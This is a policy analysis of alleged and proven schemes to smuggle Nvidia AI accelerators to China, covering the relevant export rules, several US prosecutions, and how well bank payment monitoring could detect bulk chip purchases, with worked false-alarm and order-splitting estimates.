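The United States first restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China in October 2022. As the BIS agent Tyler Fox explains in *Criminal Complaint* (2025), the controls cover chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their "performance density" is 5.92 or more. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, and performance density relates that score to the chip's size. In November 2023 BIS extended the controls to accelerators that Nvidia had designed for China after the first rule.

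Exporters need a licence to send Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 or B200 accelerators to China, including Hong Kong. They also need one to send servers containing these accelerators, or baseboards, the circuit boards that connect up to eight of them.

When the cases below occurred, selling this hardware inside the United States required no licence. Neither did exporting it to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Taiwan, as long as it was not going on to China. A bank that saw a Malaysian company pay for H100 servers could therefore have been looking at a lawful sale. If the bank learned that the servers were bound for China, General Prohibition 10 would have barred it from financing the sale.

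In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent share of the revenue, and according to The Washington Times (2026) the administration loosened its policy in January 2026. Sales are limited to vetted customers and still need a licence. A payment from China for H200s therefore no longer necessarily indicates smuggling, but a bank would need to see the licence to know.

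EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would also need licences, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. If the rule works as described, a bank handling a Malaysian company's payment could ask for a licence that the seller previously did not need. The rule would do less to stop a buyer who orders inside the United States and then exports the goods under a false description.

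### The property company in Tampa

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used Janford Realtor, a company they owned in Tampa, Florida, as a front to buy accelerators and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company never took part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors charged both men in November 2025, along with Jing Chen and Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama.

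The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia) reports that Janford paid $2 million to Raymond, one of its suppliers. Two shipments allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

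Tom's Hardware puts the transactions' total value at $3.89 million, which is probably too low. In the Houston case, BIS valued a batch of A100s at about $7,800 each. At that price, 400 would be worth $3.1 million. At the prices the Houston buyer paid, 50 H200s would add more than $1 million, not counting the supercomputers. The published total may leave out some payments, or the buyers may not have paid in full for the shipments that agents stopped.

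Janford's name did not match its business, a type of mismatch FinCEN asks banks to look for. But its bank could not have recognised this without knowing what the $2 million was for. Property companies also buy computers, but rarely in such large numbers.

The indictment also includes money-laundering counts, nine against Ho and seven against Raymond. American law treats sending money into the country to promote certain crimes, including smuggling, as laundering, whatever the money's source. Prosecutors may be relying on that provision, since the money from China could have been clean. The provision could also help an agent justify a section 314(a) search of banks' accounts in a chip case, at least when the money comes from abroad.

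### Hao Global's money from China

The best-documented payments are those in a Houston case that prosecutors named Operation Gatekeeper. On 10 October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities, so the main facts about their purchases are no longer just allegations.

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but the company was inactive until October 2024, when, working from a vacant office suite, it began buying accelerators, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney in Houston, who called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

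Hao Global needed outside money to buy the accelerators. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The Wire China, drawing on court papers, reports that two Chinese companies paid through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million, and had paid $53 million by the time the scheme ended.

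The first order was for 60 H100 baseboards, at $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was American, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. The baseboards left for Singapore in November 2024 and then went to Hong Kong.

The payments for the second order are easier to trace. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hao Global paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. An investigator with both records could match the payments by amount and date. Matching by amount would not work in the made-up server purchase, where the amounts differ because the front company keeps a margin.

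Hsu said this order was for an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo would have seen only an American company paying its deposit, not the money from Hong Kong, which might have raised questions about an order for a Thai customer. Hao Global's bank could see the Hong Kong payment but may not have known about the Thai customer. Lenovo says Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and The Wire China found no indication in the court papers that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

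Hao Global's bank was probably in the best position to notice that a company that had done nothing for ten years was suddenly receiving millions of dollars from Asia and sending the money to a server maker. If the bank filed a suspicious activity report, the affidavits would not mention it, because such reports are confidential.

Ownership records would have helped less. Hsu was Hao Global's real owner. Fortune Global belongs on paper to Wang Lei, but The Wire China found that its website was set up with an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. One of Fortune Global's suppliers also described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary.

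BIS agents stopped the first part of the second order in Atlanta on 24 February 2025. How they identified the shipment is not public. Hsu then switched to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with labels for a made-up brand, SANDKYAN. According to another BIS agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), Fanyue Gong, who allegedly ran the relabelling, paid one worker in cash, by cheque or both. Payments like these are too small and ordinary for a bank to recognise.

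On 10 May 2025 agents learned that pallets of accelerators in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China. They sent in an undercover agent and then removed goods worth about $30 million. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that a person had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart", which would mean that a tip about the goods exposed the warehouse.

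### A false invoice and a fear of bank records

The people waiting for the accelerators thought the undercover agent had stolen them. According to Fox's affidavit, one of them offered $1 million to get them back. He said an American company would send the money and asked the agent for a fictitious invoice to justify the payment. Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia IT company, allegedly organised inspectors to check the goods. The $1 million then arrived in a Houston account that the government had set up to receive it.

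To the paying bank, this would have looked like one American company settling another's invoice. If the bank had asked for the paperwork, its customer could have produced it.

BIS then formally detained the goods and asked for an invoice and proof of payment. Employees of Yuan's parent company in Beijing allegedly considered presenting his Virginia company as the buyer and discussed which company to name as the seller. One candidate, a Colorado company, was "actually a shell company that cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny", according to a planning document quoted in the affidavit. The other was a Singapore company, but naming it might lead BIS to retrieve its bank records from SWIFT. Yuan allegedly warned that the dates on some documents would be wrong if his company posed as the buyer.

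This is good evidence that the people involved thought bank records could expose a false story. It is weaker evidence that bank records deter smuggling, because these people began worrying about the records only after they had bought the accelerators and lost them.

A missing payment can also be useful evidence. Export papers for an earlier shipment named a second Colorado company as the seller. Agents found that its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and they could not identify a valid bank account for it. If it had none, it probably never received the money for the sale described on its invoice.

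Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 the judge delayed their trial and withdrew an order requiring prosecutors to produce White House records about Trump's chip policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Prosecutors had revealed the case on the same day as the H200 announcement. A former Justice Department supervisor suggested in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* that prosecutors might need a licensing officer to testify that Trump's comments had not changed the policy in force at the time.

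### Earthmade and its Malaysian payers

In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 alone from two shipping companies in Malaysia, the same country as the supposed customers.

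The indictment cites bank records and emails. One purchase order was for 27 servers with H100 accelerators and totaled about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 per server. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged co-conspirator soon told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. If the other servers cost about the same, $176 million would have paid for around 625 servers.

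A bank comparing the payments with the export papers would have found that both pointed to Malaysia. The payers' business, shipping, was a better clue. A shipping company can pay for goods for a customer, but $176 million is a lot to advance, so the bank could reasonably have asked who the customer was. FinCEN and BIS had listed logistics firms as a red flag in November 2023, but only when the firm was the recipient in the shipping papers, not the payer.

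Agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026. The charges include conspiracy to launder money, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The charges remain allegations. What first drew investigators to Earthmade is not public.

### The Super Micro servers

In the largest case, the buyer could have passed for an important customer. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer between 2024 and 2025. They say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. The manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged.

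Press accounts of the indictment describe the servers in much more detail than the payments. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was a Thai company that passed the servers to Alibaba, but Alibaba denies receiving them. How the buyer paid the manufacturer and who supplied the money are not public. The charges listed by The Vanguard USA do not include money laundering, unlike those in the Tampa and Los Angeles cases.

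Prosecutors allege that the buyer's associates showed inspectors thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to transfer serial-number stickers. Inspectors could not have used payment records to tell whether a server was real. But a company that claims to be storing most of its servers earns nothing from the stored ones, so its bank could have asked how it was paying for the next order.

The broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that he entered the plea on a Thursday, apparently in early October 2026, but EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has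 pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant, Steven Chang, is still at large.

EconoTimes also reports that two accounts at Taishin Bank, in Taiwan, are frozen. It doesn't give their balances or say who had paid into them. They might hold a broker's commission, but would probably still reveal little about the far larger payments for the servers.

### Cases involving Thailand, Singapore and Taiwan

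In a separate American case, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, alleging that they ordered servers in the names of Thai companies. The Justice Department says that one of them, Tommy Shad English, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million in October 2023, and that 600 contained a controlled chip. Screenshots in court records, described by Fortune (2026), show one of his alleged partners telling the other to remove every reference to China.

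Nvidia says the buyers failed its checks and received no accelerators from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. If so, a supplier's checks may have stopped the purchase before a bank had the full payment to examine. The $170 million is the value of an order, so it isn't evidence that this amount was paid.

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, seems to have started with the company's imports. American officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, after it started importing billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy*. BIS later paused its inquiry at the request of the Justice Department, which took over the case.

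Megaspeed was building data centres in Southeast Asia for Chinese clients, including Alibaba. US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad, so Megaspeed had a lawful reason to receive money from China and spend it on accelerators. An investigator would have to find out whether the servers stayed in the data centres, but could not tell this from the payments.

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026. The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators entered China, according to EconoTimes, which gives no details of the payments.

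### What the payment records contributed

The table lists the payments and orders with published sums. It leaves out Megaspeed and the Keelung case, where the available figures concern goods.

| Payer | Recipient | Sum | Countries | Legal status | What payment records did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed senders in China | Janford, a supposed property company, and its associates | over $3.89 million | China, US | Charged November 2025 | Helped support the charges; trigger not public |
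| Janford | Raymond, an electronics distributor | $2 million | US | Charged November 2025 | Helped support the charges; trigger not public |
| Chinese companies, partly through intermediaries | Hao Global, a dormant company | over $50 million | China, Taiwan, Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, US | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty | Helped prove the case; trigger for the Atlanta seizure not public |
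| Hao Global | Lenovo, a computer maker | $53 million | US | As above; Lenovo not charged | Helped prove the case |
| Unnamed US company | Account set up by the government | $1 million | US | Yuan pleaded not guilty | Provided evidence after a tip about goods |
| Two Malaysian shipping companies | Earthmade, a computer company | over $176 million | Malaysia, US | Charged October 2026 | Helped support the charges; trigger not public |
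| Southeast Asian server buyer | Manufacturer believed to be Super Micro | about $2.5 billion in purchases | Reportedly Thailand, US | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large | Not public |
| Companies in Thailand | California hardware company | about $170 million ordered | Thailand, US | Charged March 2026 | Not public |

No public evidence shows that a suspicious payment prompted any of these cases. One may have, since prosecutors have good reason to keep a bank's report or a confidential source out of an indictment. But in the two cases whose origins are at least partly known, the trigger was a tip about pallets in New Jersey and a surge of imports at Megaspeed.

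Fortune Global's $1.5 million transfer is the best candidate for a payment that extended an investigation, because it tied Hao Global to the company that allegedly wanted the relabelled accelerators in New Jersey. But the same warehouse company had handled goods for both, so agents could have found the connection through shipping records first. The affidavit presents the payment and shipping evidence together and doesn't show which agents found first.

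Some of these records may be contested in court. EconoTimes says a judge excluded key evidence in one of the five American prosecutions it reviewed, but it does not identify the case or say whether the evidence was financial.

### How this differs from nuclear procurement

The sums for diverted accelerators are much larger than in earlier proliferation cases. American officials estimated that Libya paid the Khan network about $100 million for an entire enrichment programme, while the Thai companies' alleged server order was worth $170 million. Hao Global's first purchase was about 200 times the average payment in the charges against Li Fangwei, the metals trader who allegedly supplied Iran. A typical bulk order of accelerators would exceed the $500,000 minimum in FinCEN's study of Iranian payments.

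Large payments are normal in this business. Lenovo's data-centre equipment division had revenue of $17.7 billion in 2025, so the $53 million from Hao Global was about 0.3 percent of that year's sales. The same sum would have stood out at the 30-person Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for Khan.

Chip buyers also have fewer products to choose from. Khan's agents could buy aluminium or vacuum equipment from many manufacturers and have a workshop finish the parts. All the accelerators in these cases were Nvidia's, and most reached the buyer inside servers or on baseboards from a few large companies. A bank clerk who sees "H100" on an invoice can also identify the product, though not where it is going, whereas even nuclear experts could not be sure what some of the Malaysian parts were for.

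Resellers make the small number of manufacturers less useful to an investigator, because each resale puts another company between the manufacturer and the end user. Raymond's company distributed hardware from several brands. The pallets in New Jersey came with papers from a Massachusetts retailer and an invoice for 100 H200s in the name of an Australian company. In another case, the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that the owners of ALX Solutions, a company in a Los Angeles suburb, exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China.

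Some of the companies had real businesses, as Tahir's computer firm did in Dubai. Yuan's company installed and managed data centres, and its Beijing parent counts Alibaba and Tencent among its clients. Grunewald's impression is that many smugglers are opportunists, perhaps with a legitimate trading company, who realise how profitable reselling accelerators is. A bank could recognise Hao Global by its ten idle years and empty office, but a working computer distributor that adds one illegal sale to a hundred lawful ones would be harder to spot, because it would have staff, a website, regular suppliers and a history of paying for this kind of equipment.

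## Whether payment monitoring could detect a bulk accelerator purchase

In the known accelerator cases, payment records mostly helped after something else had drawn attention to the buyer. Investigators might still have found some of these buyers first by searching payment records. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on accelerator sales, but we can describe how a search would work and use error rates from tests on simulated money laundering to estimate how it would perform on a purchase of, say, 10,000 accelerators.

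### Searching from the sellers outwards

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) considered how governments might check compliance with a future treaty. They suggested that banks could flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware and monitor payments to known chip makers, and that governments could compare the results with customs data. They also named shell corporations as a way to evade such monitoring.

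Starting with the sellers makes sense because there are few of them at the top of the market. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that customers buy from Nvidia itself, from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, or through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors usually sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. An investigator could list the server makers and large distributors in an afternoon, but there is probably no complete list of resellers.

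The search would then have four steps. The table applies them to Hao Global, the dormant Houston company that bought accelerators from Lenovo.

| Step | Who holds the records | What a search could have found |
|---|---|---|
| List large payments to known server sellers | The sellers and their banks | A $1.5 million deposit to Lenovo |
| Pick out buyers that are new, or whose business does not fit | The buyer's bank and company registers | Ten idle years and an empty office |
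| Trace the buyer's funding one step back | The buyer's bank | The same sum arriving from a Hong Kong logistics company two days earlier |
| Match the payment to invoices and customs records | The seller, shipping firms and export authorities | An order supposedly for an AI company in Thailand |

Any one of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but together they would have justified a call to Lenovo. However, companies, banks and public authorities each hold some of the records, and combining those records would probably require new rules.

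Hao Global is also a favorable example for payment monitoring, because the money came from abroad just before the company spent it. If Hsu had routed the money through another American company first, tracing it back one step would have led only to that company. Tracing further back quickly becomes impractical. If each company receives money from 20 others, tracing back one step from 500 buyers leads to as many as 10,000 payers, and two steps lead to as many as 200,000.

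Customs records could help with the last step. American exporters must file shipment details electronically before export, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can read them. The research group C4ADS (2026) used Southeast Asian trade data, along with Chinese government and corporate records, to identify routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Some of the high-value shipments had no freight or insurance costs, and some had round-number import values, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. An investigator with the matching payment record could check whether anyone had paid the declared value.

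However, a careful smuggler makes sure the documents match. Avellar and Grunewald give document checks a low effectiveness rating, partly because people can forge documents. Comparing payments with export papers would not have exposed Earthmade, for example, because both pointed to Malaysia.

### How software would rank the buyers

The simplest method is a rule-based score. A bank might give a buyer two points for being less than a year old, two for receiving money from a transshipment country and three for having a business that does not fit the purchase, and send anyone with five or more points to an analyst. The analyst can see why the software picked a company. But such rules produce mostly false alarms, according to *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), and a buyer who has read FinCEN's published red flags can use a company that is two years old.

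Network analysis links companies that share a payment, an address or a director. Two buyers that seem ordinary on their own look more suspicious if the same Hong Kong firm funded both. In tests reported in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026), a conventional program that considered each transaction separately found 27 percent of the laundering, and 11 percent of its alerts were correct. The best network program found 56 percent, and 60 percent of its alerts were correct. Adding data on countries and intermediaries to another network program raised its share of correct alerts from 15 to 39 percent. This suggests that extra facts about a payment can matter as much as a better program.

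Anomaly detection looks for anything unusual and does not need examples of past crimes to learn from. That makes it tempting here, because there are so few proven chip cases.

The most useful public test is *Project Hertha*, run by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England. The project simulated 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions over a year, and planted 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. About 1 percent of the accounts were illicit. Most of the detection programs were trained on labelled examples of seven types from the first nine months of data. They then had to find illicit accounts in the last three months, including accounts from the three types absent from their training data. Each program flagged the 1 percent of accounts it scored as riskiest.

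Banks alone found 44 percent of the illicit accounts, and the payment system alone found 39 percent. Banks found 49 percent when they combined their own data with the payment system's risk scores. For the three unfamiliar types, banks alone found 33 percent. The programs flagged as many accounts as there were illicit ones, so the share they found is also roughly the share of alerts that were correct. Even with the combined data, more than half of the alerts were false.

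Only about 6 percent of the alerts from anomaly detection were correct, compared with the 1 percent expected from picking accounts at random.

An operator can reduce false alerts by accepting more missed accounts, or the reverse. When the payment system flagged only the riskiest 0.2 percent of accounts, just 5 percent of its alerts were false, but that works out to finding only roughly a fifth of the illicit accounts. At the other extreme, it found 51 percent of them, but 73 percent of its alerts were false.

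These results may overstate how well payment monitoring would detect accelerator purchases. Hertha simulated no company accounts, covered one country and did not use ownership records. Payment-system data also helped least with schemes that involved few accounts, and a front company that receives one large sum and pays one supplier uses very few. However, buying servers is a narrower activity than everyday banking, and an analyst with the invoice has far more information than Hertha's payment system had.

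The BIS Innovation Hub's earlier *Project Aurora Phase 2* did simulate payments across borders, with 29 institutions in six countries. Pooling their data made it possible to detect up to three times as much laundering and cut false alarms by up to 80 percent. Aurora's larger gains are not directly comparable with Hertha's increase from 44 to 49 percent, because Aurora compared pooling with separate rule-based systems at each bank, while Hertha assumed that each bank already had good software. The benefit of pooling data for chip purchases would probably depend a lot on how well banks monitor their own customers now.

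The shortage of examples is a bigger obstacle. In Hertha, programs trained on labelled cases did several times better than anomaly detection, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists only 12 alleged chip diverters, including a student with six chips. Investigators could add cases of electronics going to Russia, but many of those involved existing customers who changed their payment route. For now, simple rules and an experienced analyst may do about as well as more sophisticated methods.

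### How large the payments would be

The alleged Earthmade order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million comes to roughly $281,000 per server. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes eight accelerators per server as typical. If each server in the order held eight, 10,000 accelerators would require 1,250 servers and cost about $352 million at the same price.

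The true figure could be quite different. Hao Global agreed to pay about $23,000 per accelerator, with much of the money going toward baseboards without the rest of the server. At that price, 10,000 accelerators would cost about $230 million. Grunewald and Fist describe a Chinese company that ordered about 2,400 H100s through a broker for $120 million, or about $50,000 each, which would bring the cost of 10,000 to about $500 million.

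Part of this difference is the smugglers' markup. Epoch AI says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. The made-up front company in the server example kept a margin of only 5 percent. If a real one kept 50 percent, its bank would have more reason to ask questions, because ordinary distributors rarely earn that much on branded hardware. But much of the markup may go to resellers inside China, whose payments a foreign bank never sees.

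A payment of $352 million would be extraordinary for a small trading company but a normal large order for a big server maker. It is about 2 percent of the 2025 revenue of Lenovo's data-centre division. It is also less than a tenth of the $4.6 billion or more that Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, spent on Nvidia servers, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

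A correction in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) implies that companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. An order of ten thousand H100s would be 0.05 percent of that total. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so an order of this size stands out less every year.

### Estimates of how many chips smugglers moved

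Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They extrapolated from press reports, for example by multiplying the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. In October 2023 the same two researchers had seen only a 50 percent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, even assuming a concerted effort to smuggle them.

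Epoch AI's median estimate was a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. That is close to Epoch's count of individual chips, so it may not be independent evidence.

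The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate. It thinks restricted Nvidia hardware in China uses more than 1.5 gigawatts, which could mean about 1.5 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. The firm has not explained how it counted them.

A 10,000-chip order would have been about 7 percent of Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024. Stopping one would have been a substantial success, but most of the trade would have continued.

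Dividing Epoch's list of known cases by its total to estimate how much smuggling the authorities detect would largely reproduce Epoch's own assumption. Epoch could not observe undetected smuggling, so it assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch also based part of its model on Grunewald and Fist's, so the two estimates agree partly because they share inputs.

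### The false-alarm sum

Three numbers determine how useful an alert would be. Let *p* be the share of buyers who are diverters, *s* the share of diverters that the search flags, and *f* the share of honest buyers that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged buyers who really are diverters is then:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a search covers 10,000 buyers and *p* is 0.5 percent, so 50 are diverters. The first two rows of the table use illustrative error rates. The last two use rates derived from Hertha, whose tests involved personal accounts, so they mainly give a sense of scale.

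| Method | Diverters flagged (*s*) | Honest buyers flagged (*f*) | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative rules | 70% | 5% | 35 | 498 | 6.6% |
| The same with a tenth of the false alarms | 70% | 0.5% | 35 | 50 | 41% |
| Banks' software in Hertha | 44% | 0.57% | 22 | 56 | 28% |
| Anomaly detection in Hertha | 6% | 0.95% | 3 | 94 | 3% |

In the first row, 14 of every 15 alerts are wrong, even though the search catches most diverters and clears 95 percent of honest buyers. Honest buyers outnumber diverters by 199 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces hundreds of false alerts. Cutting *f* therefore helps much more than raising *s*. With *f* at 5 percent, only about 9 percent of alerts would be correct even if the search caught every diverter.

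Nobody knows the real value of *p*. Epoch's 3 percent is a share of computing power, and if a few diverters buy very large quantities, their share of all buyers could be much smaller. If *p* were 0.1 percent, only 1.4 percent of the illustrative rules' alerts would be correct. If analysts first narrowed the search to a group in which 5 percent were diverters, perhaps new trading companies with unexplained foreign funding, 42 percent of alerts would be correct. But the narrower search would miss any diverter with a long, respectable trading history.

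Even 533 alerts a year might be manageable. If each took an analyst two days, five people could probably get through them. Checking on the companies abroad would be harder. Grunewald and Fist counted only six American export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

If 6.6 percent of alerts are correct, investigators can reasonably ask a flagged buyer for the address of its data centre. Blocking the sale would be much harder to defend, since more than 90 percent of the companies affected would be honest and a large customer could take its business elsewhere.

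### Splitting the order

A buyer who worries about a $352 million payment can divide the order among several front companies. If there are *n* companies and each has a chance *q* of setting off an alert, the chance of at least one alert is:

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

If a purchase is split among ten companies, each with an independent 10 percent chance of triggering an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 65 percent. Splitting the purchase would then seem to make an alert more likely, since a single company would have had only a 10 percent chance of triggering one.

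But the formula assumes that each company's chance is independent, and the companies probably share an organiser. If one person writes all ten cover stories, opens the accounts in the same way and knows which questions the banks ask, then a method that fools one bank will tend to fool the rest. In the extreme case, the monitoring catches either all ten companies or none of them, and the chance of an alert stays at 10 percent. The real figure would probably lie between 10 and 65 percent.

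Smaller orders are also less conspicuous. A hundred companies would each need to spend only $3.5 million. If *q* fell to 1 percent, the chance of at least one alert would be 63 percent, about the same as with ten companies. If it fell to 0.1 percent, the chance would be less than 10 percent.

An alert about one of the ten companies covers only a tenth of the order, and an analyst might dismiss it along with hundreds of false ones. But if an investigator takes it seriously, a common funder, address or director could lead to the other nine companies. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) tested software designed to find people who divide money among many accounts. When the authors combined its network scores with machine learning, about 70 percent of alerts were correct in most tests on synthetic data. The method depends on seeing the whole network, which nobody could do if the ten companies used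 banks in different countries.

According to Grunewald and Fist, a shell company typically costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create online. Finding a hundred plausible directors and persuading sellers to supply all the companies would be harder. But splitting the purchase also helps the buyer avoid the manufacturer's attention, which a very large order attracts. Epoch AI cites a report that the $120 million order for H100s was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia.

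### Purchases that would look normal

Diversion is hardest to detect when the buyer is a real data-centre company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites, according to figures Epoch AI quotes. The other 50,000 might have gone to China, or might have been in storage or on their way to a site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and its payments for the servers would look the same wherever the accelerators went.

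A buyer's other payments might be more revealing. A company running 136,000 accelerators needs much more electricity and building space than one running 86,000, and should earn more from renting them out. A bank could check whether these amounts fit the number of accelerators bought, but it would need an engineer's help, and a company that was slow to install its equipment could also fail the check.

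Buyers can also keep some payments out of American view by using other currencies. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so a Chinese company can pay a local dealer in yuan through a Chinese bank, which has no obvious reason to report it. If the dealer buys from a reseller elsewhere in Asia, that payment may not be in dollars either. American banks might then see only the reseller's original purchase, which could look like routine restocking.

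Resale causes a different problem, because the first purchase may be lawful. Suppose a company buys servers for its own data centre in a country where it needs no licence, uses them for a year and then sells them to a buyer in China. American export law still applies to the servers, but the original payment contained no false information, and the manufacturer is generally not liable if it did not know about the resale. To catch the sale, somebody would have to keep monitoring the company long after its order passed every check.

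A smuggler can fake this too. In the $120 million case, the broker set up a Malaysian shell company for the Chinese customer and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, so a bank would have seen payments for both servers and space to house them. The accelerators went on to China some weeks later.

Chinese companies can also get computing power without moving any chips, by renting time on accelerators abroad, which is generally legal. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent.

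Payments for rented computing would be easy to see and would involve no deception. If monitoring made smuggling riskier, some buyers would presumably rent instead. That would count as a success for the export controls, but it might do little to reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers.

### Before shipment and afterwards

To stop a purchase, investigators have to act between the first payment and the shipment. In the Hao Global case, agents stopped the first part of the order in Atlanta 38 days after the deposit to Lenovo. Investigators relying on a payment search would have had to receive an alert, get records from at least two companies and send agents to the right warehouse within that time. This seems feasible if somebody reviews large payments every week, but it would not be if the bank took two months to report its suspicion.

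Buying from a reseller with servers in stock can shorten the time available to detect a purchase before it ships. A manufacturer takes a deposit early because it still has to prepare the order, but the reseller may ship soon after receiving the full payment.

Investigators have much longer to reconstruct a purchase. The alleged Earthmade order for 27 servers dates from January 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*, and the grand jury returned its indictment in September 2026. By then prosecutors could use bank records to add up ten months of payments from Malaysia. But if the allegations are true, the servers could have been running in China for more than two years.

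Monitoring is more likely to detect a repeat buyer eventually than to stop the early orders. If each order has an independent 10 percent chance of setting off an alert, a buyer who places ten orders has a 65 percent chance of at least one. But the first alert comes, on average, with the tenth order, after nine have gone through. The account history may then reveal the earlier orders, which is one reason Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate for chips than for some other kinds of smuggling. Its median of 25 percent therefore includes purchases discovered long after delivery, through any kind of evidence. Payment monitoring alone could probably stop a much smaller share before shipment.

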